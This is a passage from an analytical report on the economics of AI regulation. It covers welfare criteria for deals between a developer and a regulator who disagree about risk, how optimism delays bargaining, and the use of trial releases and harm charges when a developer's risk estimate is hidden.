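Some of the deals above work only because the developer and the regulator disagree. When the developer sells a promise to pay if harm occurs, both sides expect to profit, but their risk estimates can't both be right. Economists normally count a change as an improvement if everyone prefers it, a standard known as the *Pareto principle*. Anyone approving or funding such a deal needs to know whether that standard still applies when the parties' reasons contradict each other.

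### Agreement without shared reasons

Suppose the developer wants a system released and the regulator wants it banned. A ministry is due to decide, and both sides think there is a 50% chance it will allow release. Someone proposes handing the decision to a new panel. The developer is 90% sure that the panel would allow release, and the regulator is 90% sure that it would impose a ban. If getting its way is worth 10 to each side and losing is worth 0, each values the ministry at 5 and the panel at 9, so both support the panel. But if they agreed on how likely the panel was to allow release, at most one of them would prefer it to the ministry. At a 70% chance of release, for example, the panel is worth 7 to the developer and 3 to the regulator.

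The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such an agreement gives an outside observer, such as a legislature deciding whether to create the panel, no reason to favour it. The argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the alternative.
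2. People's preferences are not in themselves such reasons.
3. The observer may use only people's preferences and the reasons they have for them.

The observer therefore has to rely on the parties' own reasons. But the developer accepts the panel because it expects the panel to allow release, while the regulator accepts it because it expects the opposite. The observer would need a further principle to choose between these reasons, and the third premise rules that out. The panel may still be a good idea, but the parties' agreement doesn't show that it is.

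Mongin's example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life it considers backward. The other wants it because it expects just enough traffic to add some convenience, but too little to change that way of life. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once both groups agree. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to pay.

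Under Savage's theory of probability, if two people assign different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they will have infinitely many spurious agreements, in which they agree for contradictory reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds voting rule, because each group thinks that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Spurious agreements can occur even when people accept the same range of probabilities, as two politicians do in an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025).

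A critic could reject the second premise and say that consent is enough, whatever the reasons behind it. Mongin partly allows for this objection by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them. He doubts that spurious agreement discredits democratic sovereignty. By the same reasoning, the developer and the regulator might be free to sign a deal, and bound to keep it, even though their agreement isn't evidence that the deal makes anyone better off.

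The argument may also be too broad, because it would make many ordinary political compromises spurious. Mongin applies it even to people who agree on every consequence of a decision but support it because of different ones. For example, a developer might accept a six-month delay because it hurts smaller rivals, while a regulator who expects the same effects might accept it because it protects the public.

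### Finding one probability that suits everyone

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) limits the objection to differences in belief, because tastes can't be wrong. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, nobody has reason to talk them out of a swap. But suppose Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two thirds and Bill at one third, so at least one of them is mistaken.

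Under their *no-betting Pareto* criterion, a new arrangement is better than an old one if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone involved strictly prefers the new arrangement by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities under which everyone involved would still strictly prefer it if they all held those probabilities.

A person counts as involved if they prefer one of the two arrangements to the other in at least one possible state of the world. Nobody has to believe the shared probabilities.

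The oil bet fails the second condition, but a start-up deal passes it. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own $1 million, so Barry, who puts the chance at 30%, invests the money in return for half the profit. If success brings Barry $5 million and failure costs him $1 million, he expects to gain at any probability of success above one in six. Agnes no longer risks anything, so she expects to gain at any probability above zero. The deal therefore doesn't depend on their disagreement about the company.

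A pure bet between the developer and the regulator fails. In the earlier example, the developer sells the regulator a promise to pay 1 if harm occurs, for a price of 0.11. At a shared risk estimate p, the regulator expects to gain p − 0.11 and the developer expects to gain 0.11 − p, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and colleagues prove that no such bet can pass if neither party's starting position depends on whether harm occurs and neither enjoys risk. But if harm would cause the regulator a large loss and the regulator dislikes risk, a payment after harm could be insurance, which can pass.

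The cake-dividing robot in *Servant of Many Masters* also fails. It gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob otherwise. Alice prefers this rule to an even split only if the chance of a red cake is above two thirds, and Bob prefers it only if that chance is below one third.

The paid delay, in which the regulator pays the developer 0.81 to wait about 3.8 years instead of releasing today, passes the test. At a shared estimate p, waiting changes the value of release to each party by 8.96p − 0.31 before the payment. With the payment, the developer gains at any shared estimate, but the regulator gains only if the estimate is above about 12.5%. Any shared estimate above that level, including the regulator's own 20%, therefore satisfies the second condition.

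The release date tied to a perfect test does even better. Both parties prefer it to a fixed date of four years at every shared estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous, because it is worth more to them in either case. If the system is benign, release after one year is worth 0.90 to each party, against 0.67 after four. If it is dangerous, release after 6.4 years is worth 0.44, against 0.31 after four. With the imperfect test, which is wrong 10% of the time, the rule is still better for both if their shared estimate is below about 82%, and the regulator's estimate is only 50%.

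An official who applies this criterion needs to know what each outcome is worth to the parties, but not how likely they think each outcome is. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a financial regulator asking a pension fund and a bank to name a single probability at which a large trade would benefit both. An AI developer and its regulator could answer such a question without revealing their own estimates, though either could still lie about what the outcomes are worth to it.

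However, a deal passes if both sides would gain at just one shared probability, which may be the most optimistic one. In an earlier example, the developer offered to pay the regulator 10 if harm occurred, in return for releasing after one year instead of four. Both gain from that change if the shared estimate is below about 2.3%, so it passes. If the regulator's estimate of 20% is right, the two parties together are much worse off than with the four-year date.

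The parties could also pass the test by inventing a far-fetched possibility. Gilboa and colleagues admit that if someone adds a state in which the deal brings everyone "eternal bliss", a shared belief in that state can justify almost any deal the parties already want. They reply that everyone has to agree on the list of possible states first. Allowing only probabilities that lie between the parties' own would have closed the loophole, but Gilboa and colleagues reject this restriction because once it is clear that one party is wrong, all of them may be wrong. The loophole could matter more for AI than for finance, because some people seriously expect AI to extend life by centuries.

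Another objection is that adults should be as free to act on their beliefs as on their tastes. Gilboa and colleagues answer that people can have good reason to correct a belief, and that the case for limits is strongest when an institution manages other people's money. A pension fund can't excuse poor returns by saying it chose an optimistic belief. A regulator also acts for other people, so its freedom to bet seems similarly limited. In the later paper *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the definition may be too narrow for people too unsure of the odds to settle on a single probability.

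### Checking every estimate in the disputed range

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. They bet $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner then pays $50 for a new one. Each expects to make $35, but together they lose $50 whoever is right.

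Their *belief-neutral* criterion uses every belief in the disputed range. In its basic form, this range contains each party's belief and every weighted average of them. The criterion has two versions:

- For a given weighted sum of the parties' utilities, one arrangement is superior to another if its expected sum is at least as high under every belief in the range and strictly higher under at least one.
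- Without fixed weights, an arrangement is inefficient if, under every belief in the range, some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may be different for each belief.

By the second version, the pillow bet is inefficient. If Joe's belief is right, both men would do better to leave the pillow alone and have Bob pay Joe $80. The same is true if Bob's belief is right, except that Joe would pay Bob.

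In the running example, the estimates range from 2% to 20%. With equal weights, the parties' total gain changes linearly with the estimate, so only 2% and 20% need to be checked.

| Change | Total gain if 2% is right | Total gain if 20% is right | Belief-neutral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet on harm instead of no bet | 0 | 0 | Equal, or worse if the bet has any cost |
| Paid delay of 3.8 years instead of release today | −0.27 | 2.96 | None |
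| Release after one year with a promise to pay 10, instead of release after four years | 0.29 | −1.36 | None |
| Date tied to a perfect test instead of release after four years | 0.46 | 0.37 | Better |

Unlike the no-betting criterion, this one rejects the early release with compensation as a proven improvement. But it doesn't support the paid delay either, because at estimates below about 3.5% the delay costs more than it saves. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their ranking is incomplete. Where no arrangement is efficient or inefficient across the whole range, they advise the planner not to intervene. That seems a poor rule for a dangerous technology, because a developer with a very low estimate could block every ranking and then release by default.

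The criterion is also paternalistic, since it ignores what the parties prefer given their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues call it "collective paternalism". It applies only to losses that arise when people act on conflicting beliefs, so it doesn't stop one person from putting all their savings into one company. They also require the planner to have evidence that some beliefs are distorted.

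Disagreement alone may not be enough evidence that either side is irrational. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) extends Bayesian updating to statements from a source whose workings people don't understand, such as "scenario A is at least twice as likely as scenario B". Two people who start with the same prior and hear the same statement can then reach different posteriors without either breaking the extended rule. Still, a bet between a developer and a regulator can waste money even if both are rational, just as the two men's bet ruins the pillow even if both reasoned perfectly from different priors.

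Sometimes the parties agree on the average risk, which narrows the range of beliefs the criterion must consider. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe motorists who know the average accident rate but each expect the accidents to happen to someone else. Excluding beliefs that contradict the agreed average makes it possible to evaluate a seat-belt law with the criterion. AI developers might similarly agree on how often the industry has serious accidents while each thinks its own systems are safer than average. A rule requiring all of them to take precautions could then satisfy the criterion, even though each would call the rule unnecessary for itself.

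### Using the regulator's own estimate

A simpler approach is to let the regulator judge the deal by its own 20% estimate. Welfare economists of the *ex post* school take this approach. They respect people's preferences about outcomes but use the observer's probabilities. The regulation model in the section on hidden risk estimates also uses the planner's beliefs. This standard can rank any two deals, and the third column of the table gives the results. The paid delay is a large improvement over release today, and the early release with compensation is a mistake. But at 20%, the best release date for both parties is about five years away, so even the paid delay is too short.

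One objection is that the regulator may be wrong. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that a planner often has as much trouble as everyone else telling good beliefs from bad ones. The regulator is also a party to this negotiation, so it would be judging its own deal. A separate body could judge the deal instead, but it would need a probability estimate too. Mongin complains that the ex post school never explains where the observer should get that probability, beyond advising the observer to use all relevant information.

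He also reports a deeper criticism that he finds powerful. An outcome in a model, such as "release without an accident", leads to many further uncertain events, so it is hard to say why the observer should respect unanimous preferences about outcomes but ignore unanimous preferences about gambles.

Averaging the parties' estimates can fail badly, even though it sounds fairer. Mongin gives the example of an urn that holds 90% black balls and 10% white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning zero or two. Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the right answer is 100%, but the average of their estimates is 10%. The example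 depends on each person having private evidence and not hearing the other's answer. Regulators who collect confidential estimates from several developers could face the same problem.

Formal results also show that it is hard to combine everyone's beliefs. When beliefs differ, an observer who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference has to copy one person's beliefs or tastes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the same problem arises for observers who follow much looser rules. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, opens with experts who disagree about AI and asks what a policymaker should do if all the experts' beliefs might be distorted. A policymaker who wants a decision that is robust to such errors ends up adopting a single expert's belief. Blending the beliefs is possible again if the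 experts' tastes differ and some of the experts share beliefs.

The charge of paternalism is most serious here, because the developer has to accept a judgement based on a risk estimate it thinks is ten times too high. That would be hard to defend if only the developer could be hurt, but a harmful release could hurt many other people, and the regulator is there partly to protect them.

### People outside the room

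If the developer and the regulator sign the early-release deal, moving the release from four years to one makes harm about 4.5 times as likely, whatever the starting estimate. With a starting estimate of 20%, the chance of harm rises from 2.7% to 12.1%. The compensation covers the regulator's own loss, but the public may get none of it.

The no-betting criterion takes account of these people, because anyone who isn't indifferent between the two arrangements in every state counts as involved. If some of them gain nothing from the release, they don't benefit at any shared estimate above zero, so the deal fails. If they benefit from the release as much as the regulator does and face the same loss of 10 without compensation, they gain at shared estimates below about 5%, so the second condition can be met. But they also have to prefer the deal by their own estimates, and nobody has asked them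 what those are.

Neither negotiator can safely speak for the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on major AI harms, for instance, the public's median estimate was well below the experts'. But taken literally, the first condition would let one worried citizen stop a deal from counting as an improvement, which is probably too strict for any decision that affects millions of people. Adding the public also widens the belief-neutral range, so the belief-neutral criterion would rank even fewer deals.

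The test-based date works well. If the system is benign, the choice of date makes no difference to people who gain nothing from the release. If the system is dangerous, waiting 6.4 years instead of four lowers the chance of harm from 5.4% to 1.7%.

A deal between one developer and one regulator can also leave out other sources of danger. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In one class, nobody in particular is responsible. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Setting a safe release date for each program separately wouldn't have dealt with that interaction. In another class, a company foresees widespread harm and allows it as a side effect of seeking profit. Such a company may accept an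 early date even if it agrees with the regulator's 20%, because most of the loss falls on others.

Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest judging the harm a person does to others by that person's own beliefs. This standard is demanding for the pillow bet, since each man believes he is taking the other's money, but lenient for an AI release, because it relies on the developer's 2% estimate of the danger to the public.

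## Why optimistic parties delay agreement

Differing beliefs made some of the earlier deals possible, but they can also prevent a deal when each party expects to do better by waiting or fighting than by accepting anything the other would offer. Economists call such parties *optimistic*. In their models, the parties are optimistic about their bargaining power, such as their chances of winning in court or of being able to dictate terms next year, rather than about whether an AI system will cause harm. But a dispute about harm can turn into a dispute about bargaining power, and then these models apply.

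### The settlement condition

Suppose the regulator refuses to let the developer release its model, and the developer sues. Permission is worth $100 million to the developer, and the regulator puts the cost of the release at the same amount. The developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and the regulator thinks the developer has a 40% chance. The case would cost the developer $10 million and the regulator $15 million. They could settle if the government paid the developer to drop the case.

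The developer expects to make 0.8 × 100 − 10 = $70 million from going to court, so it won't settle for less. The regulator expects to lose 0.4 × 100 + 15 = $55 million, so it won't pay more than that, and there is no payment both would accept.

In general, a settlement has to give the developer at least what it expects from court and cost the regulator no more than it expects to lose there. Both are possible only if

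p_D × J − c_D ≤ p_R × J + c_R

where J is the sum at stake, p_D and p_R are the two sides' estimates of the developer's chance of winning, and c_D and c_R are their costs. Rearranging gives the settlement condition:

(p_D − p_R) × J ≤ c_D + c_R

The parties can settle only if the difference between their probabilities, multiplied by the sum at stake, is no more than their joint cost of fighting. Here the product is $40 million, which exceeds the joint cost of $25 million. If the regulator raised its estimate to 60%, the product would fall to $20 million, and any payment from $70 million to $75 million would suit both.

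William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed this analysis in the early 1970s. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, surveys the research that followed and notes that in this simple model the parties go to trial only when, by their own estimates, it is the best plan. But an outsider who thinks the chance is 60% would conclude that they wasted $25 million.

The 2% and 20% risk estimates affect this calculation only by changing how much each party has at stake. Suppose the regulator is so worried about harm that it counts the release as a $150 million loss. It would then pay up to 0.4 × $150 million + $15 million = $75 million, and the parties could settle. In this example, disagreement about harm makes a settlement easier, while disagreement about the court makes it harder.

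Yildiz describes work by Andreoni and Madoff showing, in theory and in an experiment, that all-or-nothing rulings magnify optimism. Suppose the developer expects the judge to find its case 60% convincing, and the regulator expects the judge to find the developer's case 40% convincing. If the judge must either allow the release or forbid it, each side is sure it will win, so their estimates of the developer's chance of winning differ by 100 percentage points. If the judge can award a share of the stake in proportion to the strength of the case, their estimates of the developer's share differ by only 20 points, and they settle. A licensing body that can approve a limited release should therefore see more settlements than one that can only approve or reject a release.

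Farber and Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism alone can't explain why negotiators settle more often when an arbitrator has to choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can impose any terms.

### Evidence that people overrate their own case

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested whether merely taking a side makes people optimistic. They gave pairs of students the same file on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. They then had half an hour to settle, and delay cost them both money. If they didn't settle, the judge's award decided the payment.

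In a 1995 experiment, some students learned their role before they read the file and others learned it afterwards. The pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for those who learned them afterwards. The motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by about $18,500 in the first group and about $7,000 in the second. The students seem to have read the file in their own side's favour. Private information and long-held differences of opinion can't easily explain the result, because everyone had read the same file and the experimenters had assigned the roles.

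In a later experiment by the same group, asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the failure rate from 35% to 4%. A developer and a regulator could do this exercise before a meeting, even though they can't read a safety report before they know which side they are on.

Students playing for a few dollars may behave differently from professionals with careers at stake. But Yildiz reports that a survey of union and school-board presidents in Pennsylvania also found a substantial self-serving bias in how they saw teachers' pay. People in these studies expected others to be biased but didn't recognise the bias in themselves. This matters because the theory assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and thinks they are wrong.

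Lawsuits provide some evidence with larger stakes. Watanabe (2006) studied medical malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999, which took 1.7 years on average to settle. He estimated that plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 96% chance of winning, while defendants gave the plaintiffs 30%. The true figure was about 50%. He inferred these beliefs by fitting a model that already assumes optimism and learning, so his estimates show that optimism could explain the delays but don't establish that it did.

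### Why lasting optimism can lead to a quick deal

A lawsuit ends with a judge. In most negotiations the parties can keep talking, and it then matters whether they expect to stay optimistic.

Suppose a deal today is worth 100, a deal next month is worth 60, and a later deal is worth nothing. Whoever makes the offer next month can demand all 60, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. Each side is sure that it will make that offer, so each expects 60 from waiting and won't accept less today. Together they demand 120, but there is only 100 to share, so both know today that they won't agree until next month.

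This explanation for deadlock depends on the talks being short, as Yildiz shows in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*. In the following table, the same two parties have four monthly rounds, each delay again removes 40% of the remaining value, and each party is certain that it will make every future offer. The figures come from working backwards from the last round, and each is a percentage of what a deal is worth in that round.

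| Round | What each side expects from waiting | What they demand together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 0 | 0 | Deal; the side making the offer takes 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | No deal |
| 2 | 36 | 72 | Deal; the side making the offer takes 64 |
| 1 | 38.4 | 76.8 | Deal |

In round 2, both sides know that a refusal would lead to another failure in round 3, so they would rather agree than wait two months. In round 1, each side is still sure that it will make the offer in round 2, but it expects to get only 64 from that offer because the other side will insist on 36. A month's delay reduces the value of that 64 to 38.4, which isn't enough to prevent a deal in round 1.

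Yildiz's 2003 theorem generalises this example. Two parties divide a fixed sum that loses value with every round of delay. They know each other's beliefs, and nothing that happens in the talks changes their beliefs about later rounds. If they will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately, however optimistic they are. A standoff can occur only near the end of the talks, and it can't last longer than the sum takes to lose about half its value. If the sum loses 1% each round, that is at most 68 rounds.

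The reason is easiest to see in the equation for what the two sides together expect in a round that ends in a deal:

total expected now = 1 + optimism × (1 − δ × total expected next round)

The sum to be divided is 1, and δ is the fraction of value that survives one round. *Optimism* is the sum of the two sides' probabilities of making the offer, minus 1, so it is zero when they agree about the odds. The bracket is the advantage of making the offer. If both sides expect a lot from the next round, little is left for the side that makes an offer now, so the advantage is small and disagreement about who will have it hardly matters. When each round of delay destroys 1% of the value and each side is certain it will make every offer, the two sides together expect only about 100.5% of the sum. Waiting a round reduces this to 99.5%, which is less than the full sum, so a deal is possible today.

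The right to make an offer is a convenient way to model bargaining power, which in practice might come from public support, money or the law. Whatever the source of that power, it seems plausible that a party has little to gain by waiting for a concession if it expects its opponent to be just as stubborn next year.

The theorem doesn't cover a party that plans to leave the talks. Suppose each side believes it will soon be able to get more than half of the total value without the other's consent. The developer might expect to release the model in another country, and the regulator might expect a new law to ban the model. No deal can then satisfy both, however long the talks could last, because neither needs the other to give in.

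By contrast, disagreement about how likely the talks are to collapse need not delay a deal. Yildiz shows that if a collapse would leave both parties with nothing, they agree immediately even when their estimates of its probability are far apart. Neither side gains from a collapse, so neither has a reason to wait for one. Similarly, if the regulator thinks an accident that would ruin both parties is likely and the developer thinks it is unlikely, that difference alone doesn't make them put off an agreement.

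### Waiting for the other side to learn

The 2003 theorem assumes that the parties don't learn about their future power during the talks. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) drops that assumption. A party that believes it is strong expects events to prove it right, and expects its opponent to notice and concede. If both sides think this way, each waits for the other to concede.

In the model, each side observes who gets to make the offer in each round and updates its beliefs. Suppose the developer starts as if it had already seen ten rounds, eight of which favoured it, while the regulator starts as if only two of the ten had favoured the developer. The developer therefore gives itself an 80% chance of making any future offer, and the regulator also gives itself 80%. Their optimism is 0.6. After t more rounds it is

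optimism = 6 / (t + 10)

This falls quickly at first and then slowly. If each round of delay reduces the value by 1%, the model with these numbers predicts no deal for the first 11 rounds and a deal in the twelfth, whatever happens before then. The total loss is about 10% of the value. With other numbers, it can be 17% or more.

Both parties know the date from the start, and some agreement today would leave them both better off. They can't agree on the terms because each expects the next 11 rounds to strengthen its own position and wants a deal today to reflect that, but neither expects the other's position to strengthen.

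The parties settle when learning becomes slow, even though they still disagree. When they settle in the twelfth round, their optimism is still 0.29, almost half its starting level. It would take 584 rounds to become too small ever to cause a delay. They stop waiting because another round of evidence would change the opponent's mind too little to be worth the delay.

Firm beliefs therefore speed up agreement. Suppose the two sides start with the same 80% estimates but hold them as firmly as if they had seen a hundred rounds instead of ten. One more round would hardly change either estimate, so they agree immediately. A developer has reason to hold out for the next test result only if that result might change the regulator's mind.

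The delay depends on what the parties can write into a contract, so it is not necessarily a reason to avoid gathering evidence. Yıldız's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (2002) studies parties who can share risks and make side bets on every event they disagree about. Immediate agreement is then always a possible outcome, and usually the only one. The earlier explanations of delay assumed that such bets were impossible. If the developer expects a test to prove it right and the regulator expects the opposite, they can sign today and make the release date depend on the result, as in the test-based deals described earlier.

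Parties may also wait because they expect a deal to become more valuable. That can be sensible, but Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, finds that optimism can make them wait too long. Suppose a deal will eventually be worth 100, with a 50% chance of reaching that value each round, and each round of delay reduces its value to the parties by 10%. A single owner would take any deal worth at least 82 today. Two parties who are each sure of making the next offer would refuse anything below about 86. A developer and a regulator might therefore reject a good agreement about today's modest market because each expects to control the negotiations when the market is larger. Ortner also finds that the inefficiency disappears as the time between offers approaches zero.

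### Deadlines and elections

Negotiators often settle at the last minute. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz (2014) explain this by each side's optimism about its bargaining power on a particular future date. Suppose talks must end in December, and each side expects to have 75% of the bargaining power then. If a deal in December is worth 80% as much as a deal today, each side expects to get 60% of today's value by waiting. Together they want 120%, so no deal today can satisfy both, and they wait. In December each side can see how much power it really has, and they agree because the alternative is nothing.

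In the 2003 model, even a little uncertainty about when the deadline falls removes most of the delay. Simsek and Yildiz think this is unrealistic, because litigants often hold out even when they don't know when a court will rule. In the older model, bargaining power can switch sides at every offer. In theirs, power tends to last, so a party that is strong as the deadline approaches expects to stay strong until the end, and its strength has a large effect on its share. An uncertain or flexible deadline still shortens the delay, because the stronger party expects to have to compromise more.

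An election can have the same effect without ending the talks. It changes who holds power, and the winner usually keeps it for years. If power is otherwise very stable, the largest fraction of the deal's value that the parties will lose by waiting for the election is

largest loss = q × y / (1 + q × y)

where q is the chance that the election changes who has power, and y measures their optimism about the result if it does. If both are 0.5, the parties will wait for an election even if that costs 20% of the value. If the current leader can't run again, q rises to 1 and the figure rises to 33%. With extreme optimism, waiting can destroy half the value.

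Simsek and Yildiz compare this with lawmaking in the United States. In the 33 Congresses between 1947 and 2012, legislators passed about 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. They passed 37% fewer in the last two years of an eight-year presidency than in the first two, and 14% fewer in the two years before a mid-presidency election than in the two years after it, but the difference between these two drops isn't statistically significant. The pattern also fits simpler explanations, such as new presidents arriving with a list of popular bills, and the counts don't show what either party believed about its chances of winning.

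The example of a pending labour law could apply almost unchanged to AI. An employer and a union may postpone a wage deal if each expects last-minute amendments to favour it, because the law will set their relative power for years. A developer and a regulator might similarly postpone a testing agreement while a legislature debates whether new models need a licence.

### More than two parties

Talks among three or more developers or governments are harder than talks between two, even if nobody learns and no deadline is near. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extends Yildiz's model to three or more parties who must all agree. Moderately optimistic parties still settle immediately if the talks could go on long enough, but extremely optimistic parties may not.

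Suppose three parties have five rounds, each round of delay destroys 43% of the value, and each party is certain it will make every future offer. Nobody agrees in round 4, because each expects to take everything in round 5. In round 3, taking everything in round 5 is worth only about 32% to each party, so the others will accept that much and the party making the offer keeps about 35%. In round 2, the prospect of keeping 35% a round later is worth only 20%, so the others will accept 20% each and the party making the offer keeps 60%. But in round 1, each party expects to be the one who gets that 60%. After a round of delay it is worth about 34% to each, and three times 34% is more than 100%. They therefore fail to agree in round 1 and lose 43% of the value, even though there are several later rounds in which they could agree.

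With two parties, high hopes for the next round reduce the advantage of making an offer now, and this effect stabilizes as one works backwards from later rounds to earlier ones. With three or more very optimistic parties, the effect can be too strong to stabilize, so rounds in which a deal is possible alternate with rounds in which it isn't. This takes a lot of optimism, since three parties would each have to give themselves more than a two-thirds chance of making the next offer. In one of Ali's simulations, seven parties who each gave themselves a 90% chance of making the next offer waited three rounds and lost 49% of the value.

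Such delays do almost no harm if the parties can make offers frequently. This suggests governments whose leaders meet once a year stand to lose more from this kind of deadlock than developers whose staff talk every week. Ali also finds that majority voting can be more efficient than unanimity when the parties are optimistic, although a government or developer outside the majority might ignore the result.

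Similarly, Lorenzo Garlappi, Ron Giammarino and Ali Lazrak found that groups delay investment when their members hold different beliefs. A simple example, not from their work, shows one way this can happen. Two partners think their customers are equally likely to be mostly hospitals or mostly banks, and they can spend 1 on a pilot to find out. One partner thinks a full launch would earn 10 if the customers are mostly hospitals and lose 12 if they are mostly banks, and the other thinks the reverse. Either partner alone would pay for the pilot and launch if the result was favourable, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Together they launch only if the average of their forecasts is positive. After either result the average is −1, so they would never launch and have no reason to run the pilot.

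This inertia delays whatever the group has to approve. It can make AI safer if a joint board must approve each release, but less safe if the board must approve each new precaution.

### How a dispute about risk becomes a dispute about power

A developer that puts the risk at 2% and a regulator that puts it at 20% usually also disagree about what will happen in the coming year. The developer expects clean test results and no serious accident, and may think voters will tire of the warnings. The regulator expects a failed test or an incident that will persuade legislators to strengthen its powers. Each therefore expects the default outcome to move in its favour.

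In the earlier date model without side payments, the parties agreed to release after about six months if the developer was free to release, and after 4.0 years if the regulator could block. Suppose the legislature will vote next week on which of these rules applies. If both parties think the two outcomes are equally likely, any release date between about 1.3 and 2.6 years from now is better for both than waiting for the vote. If each is instead 90% sure that it will win, the developer won't accept a date later than about 1.2 years from now, and the regulator won't accept one earlier than about 2.8 years. Their optimism has eliminated the zone of agreement, although their estimates of the harm are still 2% and 20%.

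Economists built these models for lawsuits, wages and legislation, but the models also yield several predictions about AI talks. A stalled negotiation isn't enough to confirm any of these predictions, because talks also stall when the parties hide information or when no deal would benefit both. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to ask the negotiators in advance, and in confidence, what they expected to happen.

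| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Talks stall before a vote, court ruling or major test that each side expects to go its way, and a deal follows soon afterwards | Talks stall just as often when no such event is near, or when both sides expect the same result |
| During a stall, the negotiators agree on roughly when they will settle but not on the terms | They give very different dates, or the delay surprises them |
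| Two parties with firm, well-known views settle quickly if no deadline or decisive event is near and neither plans to walk away | Such parties hold out for a long time |
| Parties settle earlier if they can make the terms depend on the disputed event | They wait just as long with such clauses available |

The second prediction is especially useful for ruling out hidden information as the cause of delay. In the usual models of bargaining with private information, delay is possible but not certain, and a party with a weak position often settles at once. In Yildiz's model of learning, both sides know from the start that they will wait, and for how long. Optimism is a good explanation if a developer and a regulator each privately forecast a deal soon after the next election but each expects the better terms, and not if they forecast the same winner and still refuse to sign.

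There have been too few AI negotiations for a count like the one for Congress. A few cases that fit wouldn't prove much either, because most years contain some election, hearing or test that someone could cite afterwards to explain a delay. Checking the explanation fairly requires naming the decisive event before the talks stall.

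## Regulating developers whose risk estimates are hidden

A regulator that can block a release doesn't have to bargain with the developer, but it may still have to guess how risky the developer thinks the release is. A developer that puts the risk at 2% will respond to a tax or a fine differently from one that puts it at 15%, and neither has to reveal its estimate. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper not yet peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) look for rules that still work when the regulator doesn't know the developer's estimate. They conclude that the regulator should limit how many people can use a new system at first, then approve or withdraw it based on the results of that trial.

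### A trial release that may produce information

The model has one developer, a population of identical households, and two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or only to some people, which the paper calls *beta testing*. The more people use the system, the more likely they are to produce information about its dangers. In the second period, the developer either releases the system widely or withdraws it. Users pay for the system and benefit from it, but harms such as fraud or political polarisation fall on everyone and grow with the number of users.

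The developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and the regulator shares society's beliefs. Neither treats the other's opinion as evidence, but both learn from the trial.

This example uses the 2% and 20% estimates in a simplified version of the model. The numbers are this report's own illustration. Each user gets a benefit of 1 per period, which the developer collects as the price. If the system is harmful, the public loses 10 per user per period, and the developer bears none of that loss. The regulator puts the chance that the system is harmful at 20%, and the developer puts it at 2%. The chance that a trial reveals whether the system is harmful is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, so a trial on 1% of people has a 10% chance and a trial on 25% has a 50% chance. Both periods count equally.

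By the regulator's estimate, each participant causes an expected harm of 2 and gains 1, so the trial costs society 1 per participant. A trial that reveals the truth is worth 0.8 per head of population, because there is an 80% chance that everyone can then use the system safely. If m is the share of people in the trial, its value per head is

value of trial = 0.8 × √m − m

This is highest when 16% of people take part. The trial then has a 40% chance of revealing the truth and is worth 0.16 per person. If it reveals nothing, the regulator keeps the system off the market.

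With no rules, the developer sells to everyone in both periods, whatever it learns. By the regulator's estimate, that costs society 2 per head.

### Charging the developer for harm

Economists' usual remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm that someone does to others. The regulator could charge the developer after harm occurs, much as a court does when it awards damages. If the developer shares the regulator's beliefs, this works perfectly, because the developer faces all the costs and benefits of its decisions and so chooses the 16% trial by itself.

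An optimistic developer expects to pay too little. Guerreiro and colleagues give an equation for the gap, which in words is

developer's expected payoff = society's expected gain + (harm per user the regulator expects − harm per user the developer expects) × number of users

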